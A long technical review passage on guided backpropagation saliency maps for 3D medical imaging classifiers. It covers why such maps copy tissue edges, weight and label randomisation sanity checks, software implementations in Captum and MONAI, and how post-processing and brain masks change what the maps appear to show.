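The mathematics doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. A 3 × 3 × 3 filter on a scan with one value per voxel has 27 weights, as many as a 3 × 3 filter on a colour photograph, so the estimate of how many filters are needed stays the same. More filters are needed when 3D filters are larger, because a 5 × 5 × 5 filter has 125 weights and a 7 × 7 × 7 filter has 343.

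The assumption of many filters is harder to satisfy in 3D networks, which use so much memory that their first layers often have few filters. With only eight filters, a patch can produce at most 256 combinations of active and inactive units, and the guided rule then drops some of the active ones. An average over so few filters can only roughly resemble the patch and depends on which filters the rule keeps, so small 3D networks may produce noisier maps that vary more with the weights and the class.

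There are hints of this in work on 3D networks. *M3d-CAM* describes guided maps of medical images as "noise-like", though it also warns that they do not discriminate between classes. In *Interpretation of 3D CNNs for Brain MRI Data Classification*, Kan, Aliev and colleagues (2020) trained a network with three hidden layers to tell men's brain scans from women's. They found guided maps "very sensitive to the slightest changes in the model weights", whereas the theorem predicts that the weights of a large random network hardly matter. But they report no measurements of this sensitivity, and a map could change with the weights while still following the anatomy.

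Batch normalisation, which many 3D networks use, probably makes less difference. It rescales each feature map and adds an offset. Both values are normally fixed after training, so this amounts to rescaling a filter and setting a threshold for its activity. Random filters whose responses exceed the threshold still have only the patch's pattern in common, so their average still resembles the patch, but patches with low values may be missing from the map.

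Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, complicate the backward pass because the signal can bypass layers. ResNet-50 has both skip connections and batch normalisation, but Nie and colleagues got much the same results with it as with VGG-16. They noticed a grid-like texture in the maps, which they tentatively attributed to the skip connections and left for later work.

All these tests of image recovery used photographs. No published study seems to measure how closely guided maps from a trained 3D medical network resemble the scans, or how the resemblance changes with the number of filters. It is also unclear how much the network's task matters. Sixt and colleagues suggest that low-level features may be enough to detect Alzheimer's disease on MRI. If so, a map dominated by the early layers could still highlight some structures that the model uses, but it would also highlight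 others that the early layers detect and the later layers don't use.

### Why tissue borders are bright

Even the theorem for random networks implies that borders should stand out. Nie and colleagues get an exact copy of the image only by assuming that ‖yⱼ‖ is the same for every patch. This is false for a brain scan, where bright tissue gives much larger values than dark fluid. Without that assumption, their formula divides each patch by its own ‖yⱼ‖, which removes most of the difference in brightness between uniform regions.

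Suppose a row of voxels crosses from bright tissue, with intensity 4, into dark fluid, with intensity 1. With filters three voxels wide, the formula gives these values, apart from a constant factor:

| | Tissue | Tissue | Tissue | Tissue | Fluid | Fluid | Fluid | Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guided map | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.85 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

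Away from the border, tissue and fluid get the same value, although one is four times as bright as the other in the scan. Only the border stands out, with a high value on one side and a low value on the other. (If preprocessing has made some intensities negative, uniform regions instead take one of two values, depending on their sign.)

Training usually strengthens this effect. An edge-detecting filter has positive and negative weights that roughly cancel, so it barely responds to uniform tissue. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* describes a similar pattern in a network that analysed functional MRI from people with schizophrenia and healthy people. For one type of input, the first layer's saliency maps captured the edges of the default mode network, a group of brain regions active at rest. The second layer's maps were stronger inside those regions.

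Strong edges are more likely than faint ones to show up in a guided map. They are more likely to exceed a unit's threshold, and max-pooling sends the backward signal only to the largest response in each block. The guided rule itself does not favor strong edges, because it depends on whether a unit is active, not on how strongly it responds.

On a T1-weighted scan, some of the strongest edges surround the ventricles, where nearly black fluid meets bright white matter. The outer surface of the cortex also borders dark fluid. Every brain has these edges, so a guided map should highlight them in both patients and healthy people, whichever class score it explains.

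Nie and colleagues compared guided maps of photographs with the output of a simple edge detector, which subtracts the value of the left neighbour from each pixel. The two looked very similar at first glance, although the guided maps left out some of the background. The same comparison would be useful for brain scans, because readers can learn little about the model from a bright ventricle border if an edge detector makes it just as bright.

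Borders can still matter to a model. Tinauer and colleagues' Alzheimer's classifier, for example, seems to have used the outline of skull-stripped brains. But a guided map would probably highlight such a sharp outline whether or not the classifier used it, so the map alone could not have revealed the shortcut. Disease can also move a border. The ventricles grow as the brain shrinks, so their bright edges lie in different places in patients and healthy people. A statistical comparison of the two groups' maps could therefore find a difference there even if the network ignored the ventricles.

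## Tests with randomised weights and labels

A map that shows what a network has learned should change when someone erases that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues based tests on this principle in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and concluded that guided backpropagation fails them. Other researchers have since questioned both the tests and the conclusion.

The tests can only rule a method out. If a map stays the same when the weights or labels are randomised, it can't be explaining anything that the randomisation destroyed, but a map that changes may still be wrong.

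### How the tests work

In cascading randomisation, researchers use a trained network to make a saliency map of an image, then replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers. They make a new map of the same image and measure how similar it is to the original map. Then they randomise the next layer down as well, compare again, and continue until every weight in the network is random.

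Single-layer randomisation replaces the weights of one layer with random values and leaves the rest as trained. Repeating this for each layer in turn shows which layers the map depends on.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a map depends on the relationship between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues reassign the training labels at random, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7, and train a new network until it has memorised over 95% of them. This network's accuracy on new images is no better than chance. They then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. As a medical example, they argue that if a map stayed the same after someone had assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random, it could not have explained how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

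*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* applies the weight tests to Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier randomised in 17 steps, and to small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). It applies the label test only to the small networks.

They measured similarity in several ways. Spearman rank correlation compares how the two maps rank their pixels by score, and they computed it with both signed scores and absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps by their average value, their contrast and how closely their values vary together. They also correlated the maps' histograms of gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each block of 16 × 16 pixels. (These gradients are changes in brightness across the map, not derivatives of the class score.) To calibrate the measures, they compared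 plain gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and every measure averaged close to zero.

### Which layers guided maps depend on

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomised, while the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* says that guided maps do not change however much of the network is random. A correction published with the paper's code limits this claim to the higher layers, because guided maps do become distorted once the randomisation reaches the lower layers. Even when all the weights are random, the map still looks very much like the input image.

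| | Higher layers random | All layers random | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes | Changes, with more disconnected patches |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Distorted, but still resembles the image | Changes visibly, but still highlights most of the digit |

The corrected result agrees with Nie and colleagues' experiments, in which the layers after the convolutional ones made almost no difference to the map. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised single layers, guided maps stayed almost the same whichever layer they chose, so the map may only become distorted when several layers are randomised together.

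The choice of similarity measure affects the verdicts. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM had about the same high SSIM as guided backpropagation throughout the cascade, yet the paper counts Grad-CAM as passing. Grad-CAM's SSIM was probably high because large parts of its maps are flat and close to zero, and SSIM is near 1 wherever both maps are flat. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when the researchers used absolute values, but with signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

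In one of the paper's examples, the researchers trained a network to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. They made guided maps of one X-ray with the trained network and with one whose weights were all random, and found the two maps "virtually indistinguishable". This result comes from a single image judged by eye, and it seems at odds with the later correction. A more basic objection to such examples is that the bones fill the picture, so both networks might be right to highlight them.

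### When similar maps are correct

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but argue that the choice of images confounded the results. In MNIST, the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a trained network has to use it and a correct map highlights it. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, because everything else is black, and a correct map would then highlight it too. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single centred object that matches the label. Similar maps from trained and random networks on such images therefore do not prove that the saliency method ignores the model.

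They express this as a causal diagram in which the task influences the saliency map along two routes. The task determines what the trained model has learned, and it also determines which images the researchers examine. To isolate the effect of the model, one has to compare the maps within each task and then average over tasks:

effect for image x = Σₜ Pr(t | x) · [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)]

Here S(x; M) is the saliency map of image x for model M, Mₜ is a model trained on task t, and M′ is a random model. Pr(t | x) is the probability of task t given image x. Adebayo and colleagues' test is the special case that includes only ordinary tasks.

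Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a random network and a trained one should highlight different things. In the simplest task, they deleted half of the digit in a random half of the MNIST images and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete, which it did perfectly. On intact digits, its guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

For another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. On the same image, each network's guided map highlighted the object that the network had learned to recognise. The plain gradient did the same.

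Yona and Greenfeld also ran a test with photographs. Each image paired a photograph from one group of five classes, such as espresso or banana, with one from another group, such as baboon or payphone, in random positions. The correct label was always the class from the first group. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on these pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the photograph that determined the label. Maps from the same network before this training, and from a network with random weights, highlighted both. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass equally well, so these tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

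The experiment with the added shapes is good evidence that training can change what a guided map highlights, since the image was the same and only the training goal differed. But Yona and Greenfeld show only example maps and report no similarity scores. The objects are also easy to separate, because the rectangle doesn't touch the digit and the paired photographs occupy different parts of the image, whereas a hippocampus directly borders other tissue.

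Yona and Greenfeld's results are also compatible with the corrected claim of Adebayo and colleagues. They compared trained networks with completely random or differently trained ones, and never randomised the higher layers alone. The convolutional layers of a network that has to recognise rectangles can learn to ignore digits, and a guided map would show this change even if it didn't depend on the higher layers at all. A method also passes their revised test if its maps differ clearly on some of the tasks. Their results therefore refute the claim that guided maps never reflect the model, but don't show that the maps reflect it for a particular diagnosis.

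### Faults in the tests

The weight tests also have technical problems. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) examined why integrated gradients seemed to fail them. The method multiplies the accumulated gradient by the difference between the image and the blank reference, so the image's structure appears in the map whatever the weights are. Without this multiplication, the SSIM between the maps of the trained and randomised Inception networks fell by almost half. Of the eight methods compared, all those that leave the backward pass unmodified were sensitive to the weights once the multiplication was removed. Guided backpropagation involves no such multiplication, so this remedy does not apply to it.

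They also repeated the test of integrated gradients on the language model BERT, which they had trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. The method passed this time, even with the multiplication. A test result from one type of data may therefore not hold for another.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identify two deeper faults. One is that noisy maps get better results. The part of SSIM that measures whether two patches vary together is, apart from a small constant,

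2 × covariance / (variance of map A + variance of map B)

Suppose a map consists of a pattern with variance 1 and random noise with variance 3. Randomisation leaves the pattern unchanged but replaces the noise. The covariance between the maps is then 1 and each map has a variance of 4, so the formula gives 2/8 = 0.25. The same pattern without noise would score 1. The noisy method seems to depend on the weights, although its pattern does not. Plain gradients of deep ReLU networks are very noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity may come from noise.

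The other fault is that randomising from the top down preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to part of an image, no weights above them can make the class score depend on it, so a faithful map should leave that part dark before and after randomisation. Parts that strongly activate the lower layers tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues prove a formula for this tendency. Suppose one group of units is five times as active as another of the same size, and both feed a unit with new random weights. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it only about 6% of the time.

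Skip connections preserve even more of the signal, because much of it bypasses the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

Binder and colleagues also ran a different kind of test, in which they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph, one after another, with blurred copies and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. Across 1,000 photographs and three networks, guided maps were substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients at finding regions that mattered. This is the strongest quantitative evidence for guided maps among these studies. However, blurring changes an image most at sharp edges, which guided maps tend to highlight, so the choice of blurring may explain part of the advantage.

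In the longer version of the paper, they accept that random weights should change an explanation, but recommend using the tests only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods it affects. They suggest that randomising from the bottom up may be more meaningful, because it removes the strongly activated features.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two fixes to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of an image before the comparison, and randomises the layers from the bottom up. If the noise is independent between copies, averaging would cut the noise variance in the example above from 3 to 0.06 and raise the score from 0.25 to 0.94, which would reveal the unchanged pattern.

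On real networks, the averaging made the plain gradient look considerably less sensitive to the weights but barely affected guided maps. Even so, the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap between methods.

Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures the complexity of each map and computes

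score = (complexity with random weights − original complexity) / original complexity

Complexity here is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. A random network should produce a less informative, more complex map, so a higher score is better. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on this measure, the reverse of the original result.

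That ranking is weak support for guided maps, because a histogram doesn't record where the values are. Nie and colleagues found that a random network's guided map includes background that the trained network's map leaves out. This could raise the entropy and produce a good score, even though the random network's map is just a more complete copy of the image.

Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the original test and both repairs on a scale where 1 is perfect. The ratings ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, depending on the data, the network and the methods compared. The repaired versions usually did better than the original, but often by small margins. All the saliency methods they examined, including guided backpropagation, passed the simple yes-or-no test because their results changed to some degree when the weights became random, but none came close to the change the researchers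 would expect from an ideal explanation.

### Results on brain data

*Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022) applied the weight and label tests to networks that infer a person's mental state from functional MRI. It measured the similarity of the maps by their mutual information, which is how much one map reveals about the other. Guided backpropagation was among the better methods in both tests, along with the plain gradient and Guided Grad-CAM.

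This is the opposite of the result on photographs, but its meaning is uncertain. Two unrelated noise patterns have no mutual information, so this measure also favours noisy maps. In the study's occlusion test, the researchers blanked out the highest-scoring voxels, and accuracy fell faster with integrated gradients and LRP than with guided backpropagation or the plain gradient. On photographs, guided maps had beaten integrated gradients at occlusion and lost to it under randomisation. Both results were reversed on functional MRI, although the difference under randomisation was small. Researchers therefore have to test guided maps on the kind of scan they are studying.

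### A fair test for a 3D classifier

In a scan, the brain is aligned, centred and surrounded by black background, like an MNIST digit, so maps from any two networks will mark the empty space as unimportant. This overlap alone can produce a high similarity score. If half the voxels lie outside the brain and are zero in both maps, and the values inside are completely unrelated, the rank correlation of the absolute values over the whole volume is still 0.86.

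Unlike an image of a digit, the inside of the brain contains many structures, and only a few may matter for a given diagnosis. Nothing makes a random network's map favour those few, so a close match with the trained network's map there is much more suspicious than a match on a digit. It still isn't conclusive, because a dementia classifier may depend on the borders of the ventricles, which a random network's guided map would also highlight.

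A fair test would therefore need several comparisons:

1. Train several networks that differ only in their random starting weights and compare their maps. This shows how much similarity to expect between networks that have learned the same task.
2. Randomise the weights from the top down, from the bottom up and all at once, including the values used in batch normalisation. Record how much the class scores change at each step, since a faithful map should change little if the scores do.
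3. Train further networks on the same scans with shuffled diagnoses, and others to predict something else, such as the person's sex.
4. Compare signed maps inside the brain only, both voxel by voxel and region by region.
5. Repeat the comparison with maps averaged over many slightly noisy copies of each scan, to find out how much of any change is noise.
6. Compare every map with the output of an edge detector. If a trained network's map resembles the edges as closely as it resembles the maps of other networks trained on the same task, it gives little evidence of what they learned.

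Tests with shuffled labels can be hard to interpret on small medical datasets. A 3D network trained on shuffled labels may memorise a few hundred patients by the shape of their ventricles or the folds of their cortex, and a faithful map would then highlight the same anatomy as it did for the network trained on the true labels. Yona and Greenfeld's approach avoids this problem. Researchers could add a faint artificial mark to half the scans, train one network to detect the mark and another to make the diagnosis, and compare the two networks' maps of the same scans.

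*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions in the Diagnosis of Glaucoma Based on Fundus Imaging* compared saliency by region, dividing photographs of the retina into seven sectors, including the background. For 148 test images, the researchers correlated the sector scores of trained networks with those of randomised ones. The correlations were at most about 0.25 in absolute value, so the researchers kept all the saliency methods they had tested. Regional scores suit studies that draw conclusions about anatomical regions, but they can fail to show that a saliency map is copying fine edges within a region.

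*LAYER*, a study of low back pain, randomised its imaging network and found that the average saliency of the tissue layers fell significantly. The researchers took this as confirmation that the saliency scores depended on learned weights. But a random network can produce weaker signals everywhere and still rank the tissue layers in the same order, so the test should also compare the rankings.

Studies that publish a group map should run the randomisation test on that map too. Averaging over patients removes noise and individual differences but keeps the anatomy that everyone shares, so a trained and a random network could produce quite different maps for each patient but similar maps for the group.

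No published study seems to have run this full set of comparisons on guided maps from a 3D classifier of structural MRI or CT scans. The survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* presents both the weight and label tests. Randomising the weights requires no retraining, so a team that already has a trained network and its guided maps could run the weight test with little extra computation.

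## Applying the rule to a volumetric network

Guided backpropagation takes only a few lines of code on a 3D network because several libraries include the modified ReLU step. But the resulting map also depends on choices made before and after the backward pass, and in some networks the libraries never apply the modified step.

### From a trained network to a finished map

The program first puts the network in evaluation mode. This turns off dropout, which sets random units to zero during training, and fixes the values used in batch normalisation. The scan needs the same preprocessing as the training scans.

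The next step is to choose which class to explain. By default, MONAI, an open-source library for deep learning on medical images, computes the map for the highest-scoring class. If the network wrongly classifies a patient as healthy, that patient's map explains the "healthy" score, so the maps of a group of patients may not all explain the same score.

The backward pass should start from the class score, but software starts from whatever the network returns. Captum, a library of explanation methods for networks built with the PyTorch framework, gives a usage example in which the network returns probabilities. With two classes, A and B, the signals that reach the two scores from the probability p of class A are

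∂p/∂S_A = p(1 − p) and ∂p/∂S_B = −p(1 − p)

This is the signal for the difference S_A − S_B, multiplied by p(1 − p). The guided rule depends only on signs, so this positive multiplier changes the map's brightness but not its pattern. The result is a guided map of the score difference. In the worked example with two voxels, it would be proportional to (2, 2), whereas the guided map of score A is (1, −1). The multiplier falls from 0.24 at p = 0.6 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so a confident prediction can give a map about 24 times fainter.

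The program then installs the guided rule at each ReLU and runs one forward and one backward pass. Captum attaches a function to each ReLU it finds and removes the function afterwards. MONAI temporarily swaps the ReLUs for versions with the guided rule built in. AUCMEDI, a medical imaging library for the Keras framework, makes the same swap in a copy of the network.

Guided backpropagation produces one value for every input value. If the network receives two kinds of MRI scan as separate channels, each voxel gets two values, and the researchers have to merge them. AUCMEDI takes the signed maximum, so values of 1 and −5 become 1. Taking the largest absolute value would give 5, and adding them would give −4. Each value is a change in score per unit of intensity, so a channel that runs from 0 to 1 tends to get much larger values than one that runs from 0 to 1,000.

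Finally, the program reverses any cropping, resampling or alignment so that the map fits the original scan. This cannot add detail that the scan never had. If preprocessing turned 3 mm CT slices into 1 mm voxels, the map has about three slices for every original one, and the differences between them partly reflect interpolation.

### Cost in passes and memory

Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists one forward and one backward pass per scan for guided backpropagation, the same as for the plain gradient. Integrated gradients needs one of each for every step along its path, and Captum's *Layer Attribution* page gives 50 steps as the default. Occlusion needs one forward pass per patch and no backward passes. For a scan of 160 × 192 × 160 one-millimetre voxels, this gives:

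| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation averaged over 25 noisy copies | 25 | 25 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Occlusion, separate 32 mm cubes | 151 | 0 |
| Occlusion, separate 8 mm cubes | 9,601 | 0 |

The occlusion counts include one pass for the intact scan. If every pass took half a second, a guided map would take one second, integrated gradients 50 seconds, and occlusion with 8 mm cubes about 80 minutes.

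Memory is often the tighter limit in 3D. A backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and a single layer with eight full-resolution feature maps takes up about 157 MB for this scan. Running all 50 steps of integrated gradients at once would need 7.9 GB for that layer alone. Captum can process the steps in small batches, which brings memory use close to that of a guided map without adding passes. Occlusion needs no backward pass, so it can discard each layer's output once later layers have used it. Guided backpropagation is clearly the least demanding of these methods, but for a few hundred scans the extra computation is rarely a good reason to leave out integrated gradients.

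### Which activation functions the software changes

A PyTorch program can apply a ReLU either as a module, which is a named component that other software can find, or as a direct function call, which leaves no such component. The network's output is the same either way.

Captum applies the guided rule only to components of PyTorch's ReLU class. According to its documentation, the rule won't work properly where a network calls the ReLU function directly. The restriction also excludes several similar activation functions. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.activation*, ReLU6, which caps the output at 6, belongs to a different class, Hardtanh. Leaky ReLU, which lets a small fraction of each negative value through, has its own class, as do the smooth functions GELU and SiLU.

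MONAI searches by name instead, and replaces every component whose name contains "relu". The two libraries can therefore treat the same network differently:

| Activation in the network | Captum | MONAI |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU component named "relu1" | Applies the guided rule | Applies the guided rule |
| ReLU component named "act" | Applies the guided rule | Leaves it unchanged |
| Direct call to the ReLU function | Leaves it unchanged | Leaves it unchanged |
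| ReLU6 component named "relu6" | Leaves it unchanged | Replaces it with an uncapped ReLU |
| Leaky ReLU component named "leaky_relu" | Leaves it unchanged | Replaces it with an ordinary ReLU |
| GELU or SiLU component named "act" | Leaves it unchanged | Leaves it unchanged |

The two replacements in the last column cause a separate problem. They also change the forward pass, so the map explains a slightly different network from the one that made the diagnosis.

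None of these cases produces an error. Captum always displays a message that it is modifying ReLU activations, even if it finds none. If a network mixes ReLU modules with direct calls to the ReLU function, Captum applies the guided rule in some layers and the plain gradient's rule in others, so the resulting map is neither a guided backpropagation map nor a plain gradient map.

A ReLU has no weights, so a programmer can fix direct calls by replacing each one with a ReLU component, without retraining the network or changing its output. Researchers should also compare the number of activations the software changed with the number in the network's design.

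### Networks without ordinary ReLUs

Guided backpropagation changes only the backward step through ReLUs, so in a network without them it returns the plain gradient. According to Captum, the method makes sense only for models that contain ReLUs.

This matters for vision transformers, which divide an image into blocks and let the representation of each block draw on all the others. They usually use GELU, defined as

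GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Running Captum's guided backpropagation on a transformer with only GELUs returns a plain gradient map under the wrong name. The evidence that guided maps copy the input image would not apply to it, while the noisiness of plain gradients would. A comparison of the two methods on such a network would find perfect agreement, which could look like independent confirmation.

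The rule does not extend easily to GELU, because a GELU has no clear division between active and inactive units. At x = −1 its output is −0.16 and its slope is −0.08, so a positive backward signal comes out negative. Blocking negative signals there too would be a new method that needs its own tests. Transformers also use multiplications and softmax functions, which the guided rule does not cover.

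Researchers can detect a complete failure to apply the rule by subtracting the plain gradient map from the guided backpropagation map for the same scan. In a deep network with correctly modified ReLUs, the maps should differ, so a difference of zero everywhere almost certainly means that the software changed nothing. This check can't detect a partial failure. Readers also can't tell from a published map whether the software applied the rule correctly if the study doesn't report its activation functions and how the code applies them.

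### M3d-CAM

The *M3d-CAM* library makes it easy to produce saliency maps of 3D scans. One line of code connects it to a trained PyTorch network, and it then generates a map each time the network processes a scan. It can also compare the maps with masks drawn by experts, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Its developers state that guided maps are "neither class nor layer discriminant". The maps may not depend on the class partly because of how the backward pass starts. The developers describe setting every class except one to zero before the backward pass for Grad-CAM, but sending back the output without this step for guided backpropagation. If the code works as described, it produces only one guided map per scan, whichever class the user wants to explain. This limitation adds to the guided rule's own weak class sensitivity.

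A guided backpropagation map doesn't depend on a choice of layer, because the method always runs from the output back to the voxels. A Grad-CAM map changes with the layer whose activations it uses, and *M3d-CAM* lets users choose that layer.

The developers illustrate the library with a chest X-ray classifier and two segmentation networks, which outline structures instead of assigning a diagnosis. Only one example, a segmentation network, is in 3D. The paper therefore shows that the software runs on volumes but gives no evidence about maps for 3D classifiers.

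### A foundation model for cancer on CT

*Foundation model for cancer imaging biomarkers* (Pai, Bontempi and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger application. A foundation model is a network trained on a large unlabelled dataset and then adapted to several tasks. This one was a 3D ResNet50, trained on 11,467 lesions from the CT scans of 2,312 patients. Its input was a cube of tissue 50 mm wide, centred on the lesion. The researchers adapted it to identify where in the body a lesion was, and to predict whether a lung nodule was malignant and whether a patient with lung cancer would survive for two years.

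To explain the adapted networks, they used MONAI's smooth guided backpropagation, which applies SmoothGrad's noisy copies to guided maps. The default settings in MONAI use 25 copies, with noise whose standard deviation is 15% of the scan's intensity range. However, by default the code does not average the maps. If gᵢ is a voxel's guided value in copy i and n is the number of copies, it computes

combined value = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) / n

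A voxel with a value of +1 in all 25 copies gets 0.2. A voxel that flips between +1 and −1 also gets 0.2, although its average is close to zero. The default discards signs, so it doesn't cancel random fluctuations, even though cancelling them is the main reason for adding noise. Users can switch to an ordinary average with one setting.

The default noise is also strong for CT. On the Hounsfield scale, air is about −1,000 and water is 0. A cube containing air and bone of 1,000 units would get noise with a standard deviation of 300 units, whereas most soft tissues other than fat differ from one another by less than 100. The noise would hide the contrast between a tumour and nearby muscle in each copy, and the network may respond to such images quite differently than it does to real scans. Pai and colleagues do not report the number of copies, the noise level or whether they kept the signs,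 so these problems may not affect their maps.

The maps mainly highlighted tissue in or near the tumour, but the regions varied by task. For body location, they highlighted the lesion's surroundings, such as lung tissue, bone or the windpipe. For malignancy, they highlighted the nodule but not bone. For survival, they highlighted the area around the tumour's centre and some bone.

The focus on the tumour's neighbourhood is weak evidence, because the network's input contained nothing else. No voxel in the cube is more than about 43 mm from its centre. The dark bone in the malignancy maps is more informative. Bone has strong edges on CT, so a map that only copied edges should have highlighted it. But the paper illustrates each task with only two scans, and its conclusions rest on visual inspection.

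Another problem with the survival maps is that they describe a different model from the one that predicted survival best. The best predictions came from a linear classifier that used the foundation model's 4,096 output features, with an AUC of 0.638 in the larger test group (0.5 is chance). Pai and colleagues instead mapped the network they had retrained for the task, because they considered it hard to make saliency maps for thousands of outputs. They could have added the linear classifier as a final layer, which would have given one score to explain. They also caution that technical limitations of saliency methods may restrict what the maps can reveal.

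### How post-processing changes the picture

The raw map of a scan contains millions of positive and negative values. Researchers usually process it before showing it, and each processing step can change which anatomy stands out.

The order of smoothing and taking absolute values can change how bright a tissue border appears. Suppose four neighbouring voxels across a border have the values 0, 3, −3 and 0, and a smoothing filter gives each voxel a weight of ½ and the voxels before and after it ¼ each. Smoothing first and then taking absolute values gives 0.75 at both central voxels, because the opposite signs partly cancel. Taking absolute values first gives 2.25, making the border three times as bright.

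Gaussian smoothing also moves signal between structures. If the filter is 6 mm wide at half its height, a bright border one voxel thick is still about half as bright 3 mm away. The hippocampus lies beside part of a ventricle, so smoothing can carry signal from the ventricle's bright edge into the hippocampus and count it in the hippocampus's regional score.

AUCMEDI rescales each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If the raw values run from −3 to 1, a voxel at 0 becomes 0.75 and looks important. Dividing absolute values by their maximum keeps zeros at 0, but every map still has at least one voxel at full brightness, even if the network performs no better than chance.

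**Thresholds.** Hiding low values makes a map easier to read, but the cut-off can decide which structure seems to matter. Take a map of 20 voxels in three regions:

| Region | Voxels | Value of each | Sum | Top 10% of voxels | At least 50% of maximum | At least 30% of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricle border | 2 | 10 | 20 | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Hippocampus | 4 | 6 | 24 | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
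| Cortex | 14 | 4 | 56 | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |

With the strictest threshold, the model seems to rely on the ventricles alone. The hippocampus also appears with the middle threshold, as a reader would expect for Alzheimer's disease. The cortex appears only with the loosest threshold, yet it has more than half of the total attribution.

Thresholds also affect numerical comparisons. Tinauer and colleagues compared LRP maps from their network for skull-stripped scans with maps from a network trained on a black-and-white version of the same scans. They measured overlap as the number of voxels marked in both maps divided by the number marked in either. In one comparison, the overlap was 0.31 for the top 40% of relevance and 0.17 for the top 10%. A study that reports only one threshold can therefore make two models look more or less alike than they would at another threshold.

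### Brain masks and voxels outside the brain

A brain mask sets everything outside the brain to zero. Masking the scans before training prevents the network from using the scalp and skull, whereas masking only the finished map hides any such use from the reader without changing the network's behaviour.

An earlier study by the same group shows how much such a mask could hide. In *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022) trained small 3D networks on T1-weighted scans of 128 people with Alzheimer's disease and 290 healthy people, all from one scanner. They made relevance maps with deep Taylor decomposition, a form of LRP. When the networks received whole heads, the highest relevance was in the scalp and skull, whether or not the researchers had aligned the scans to a template. There were also small clusters near the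 ventricles.

Suppose the scalp in such a map has values around 8 and the clusters near the ventricles have values around 2. A brain mask removes the scalp, and rescaling then raises the clusters to full brightness. The final image would suggest that the network detects enlarged ventricles, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, although most of the relevance was outside the brain.

Masking the scans themselves changed what the networks used, but not necessarily for the better. With skull-stripped scans, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for patients and healthy people) rose from 71–78% to 78–82%, depending on the alignment. The highest relevance moved to the surface of the brain, as in the group's later study. A simple statistical model using only three volumes (the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles) reached 82%.

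Tinauer and colleagues then trained networks on whole heads with an added penalty for relevance outside the brain. Balanced accuracy rose to 81–86%, and the maps highlighted tissue beside the ventricles. The accuracy is encouraging, but the maps are weaker evidence than they look because the training directly rewarded relevance inside the brain.

The finding about the scalp also depends on saliency maps. The higher accuracy of the skull-stripped networks shows that a classifier doesn't need the scalp, but it doesn't show that the whole-head networks used it. A direct test would alter the scalp in the test scans and measure how much the trained network's class scores change.

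*A Low-Cost Three-Dimensional DenseNet Neural Network for Alzheimer's Disease Early Discovery* used Guided Grad-CAM from the *M3d-CAM* library. The maps mostly highlighted shrunken brain areas, but sometimes highlighted bone or even the space outside the skull. The researchers concluded that the maps could help with debugging and that their preprocessing needed improvement.

A bright skull in a guided map could also come from its strong edges, and empty space can receive nonzero values too. If every voxel feeding a unit is zero, the unit's input is just its constant term. If that term is positive, the unit is active and can pass a signal back to the empty voxels. Changing those voxels could change the network's score, but that doesn't mean the empty space distinguishes patients from healthy people.

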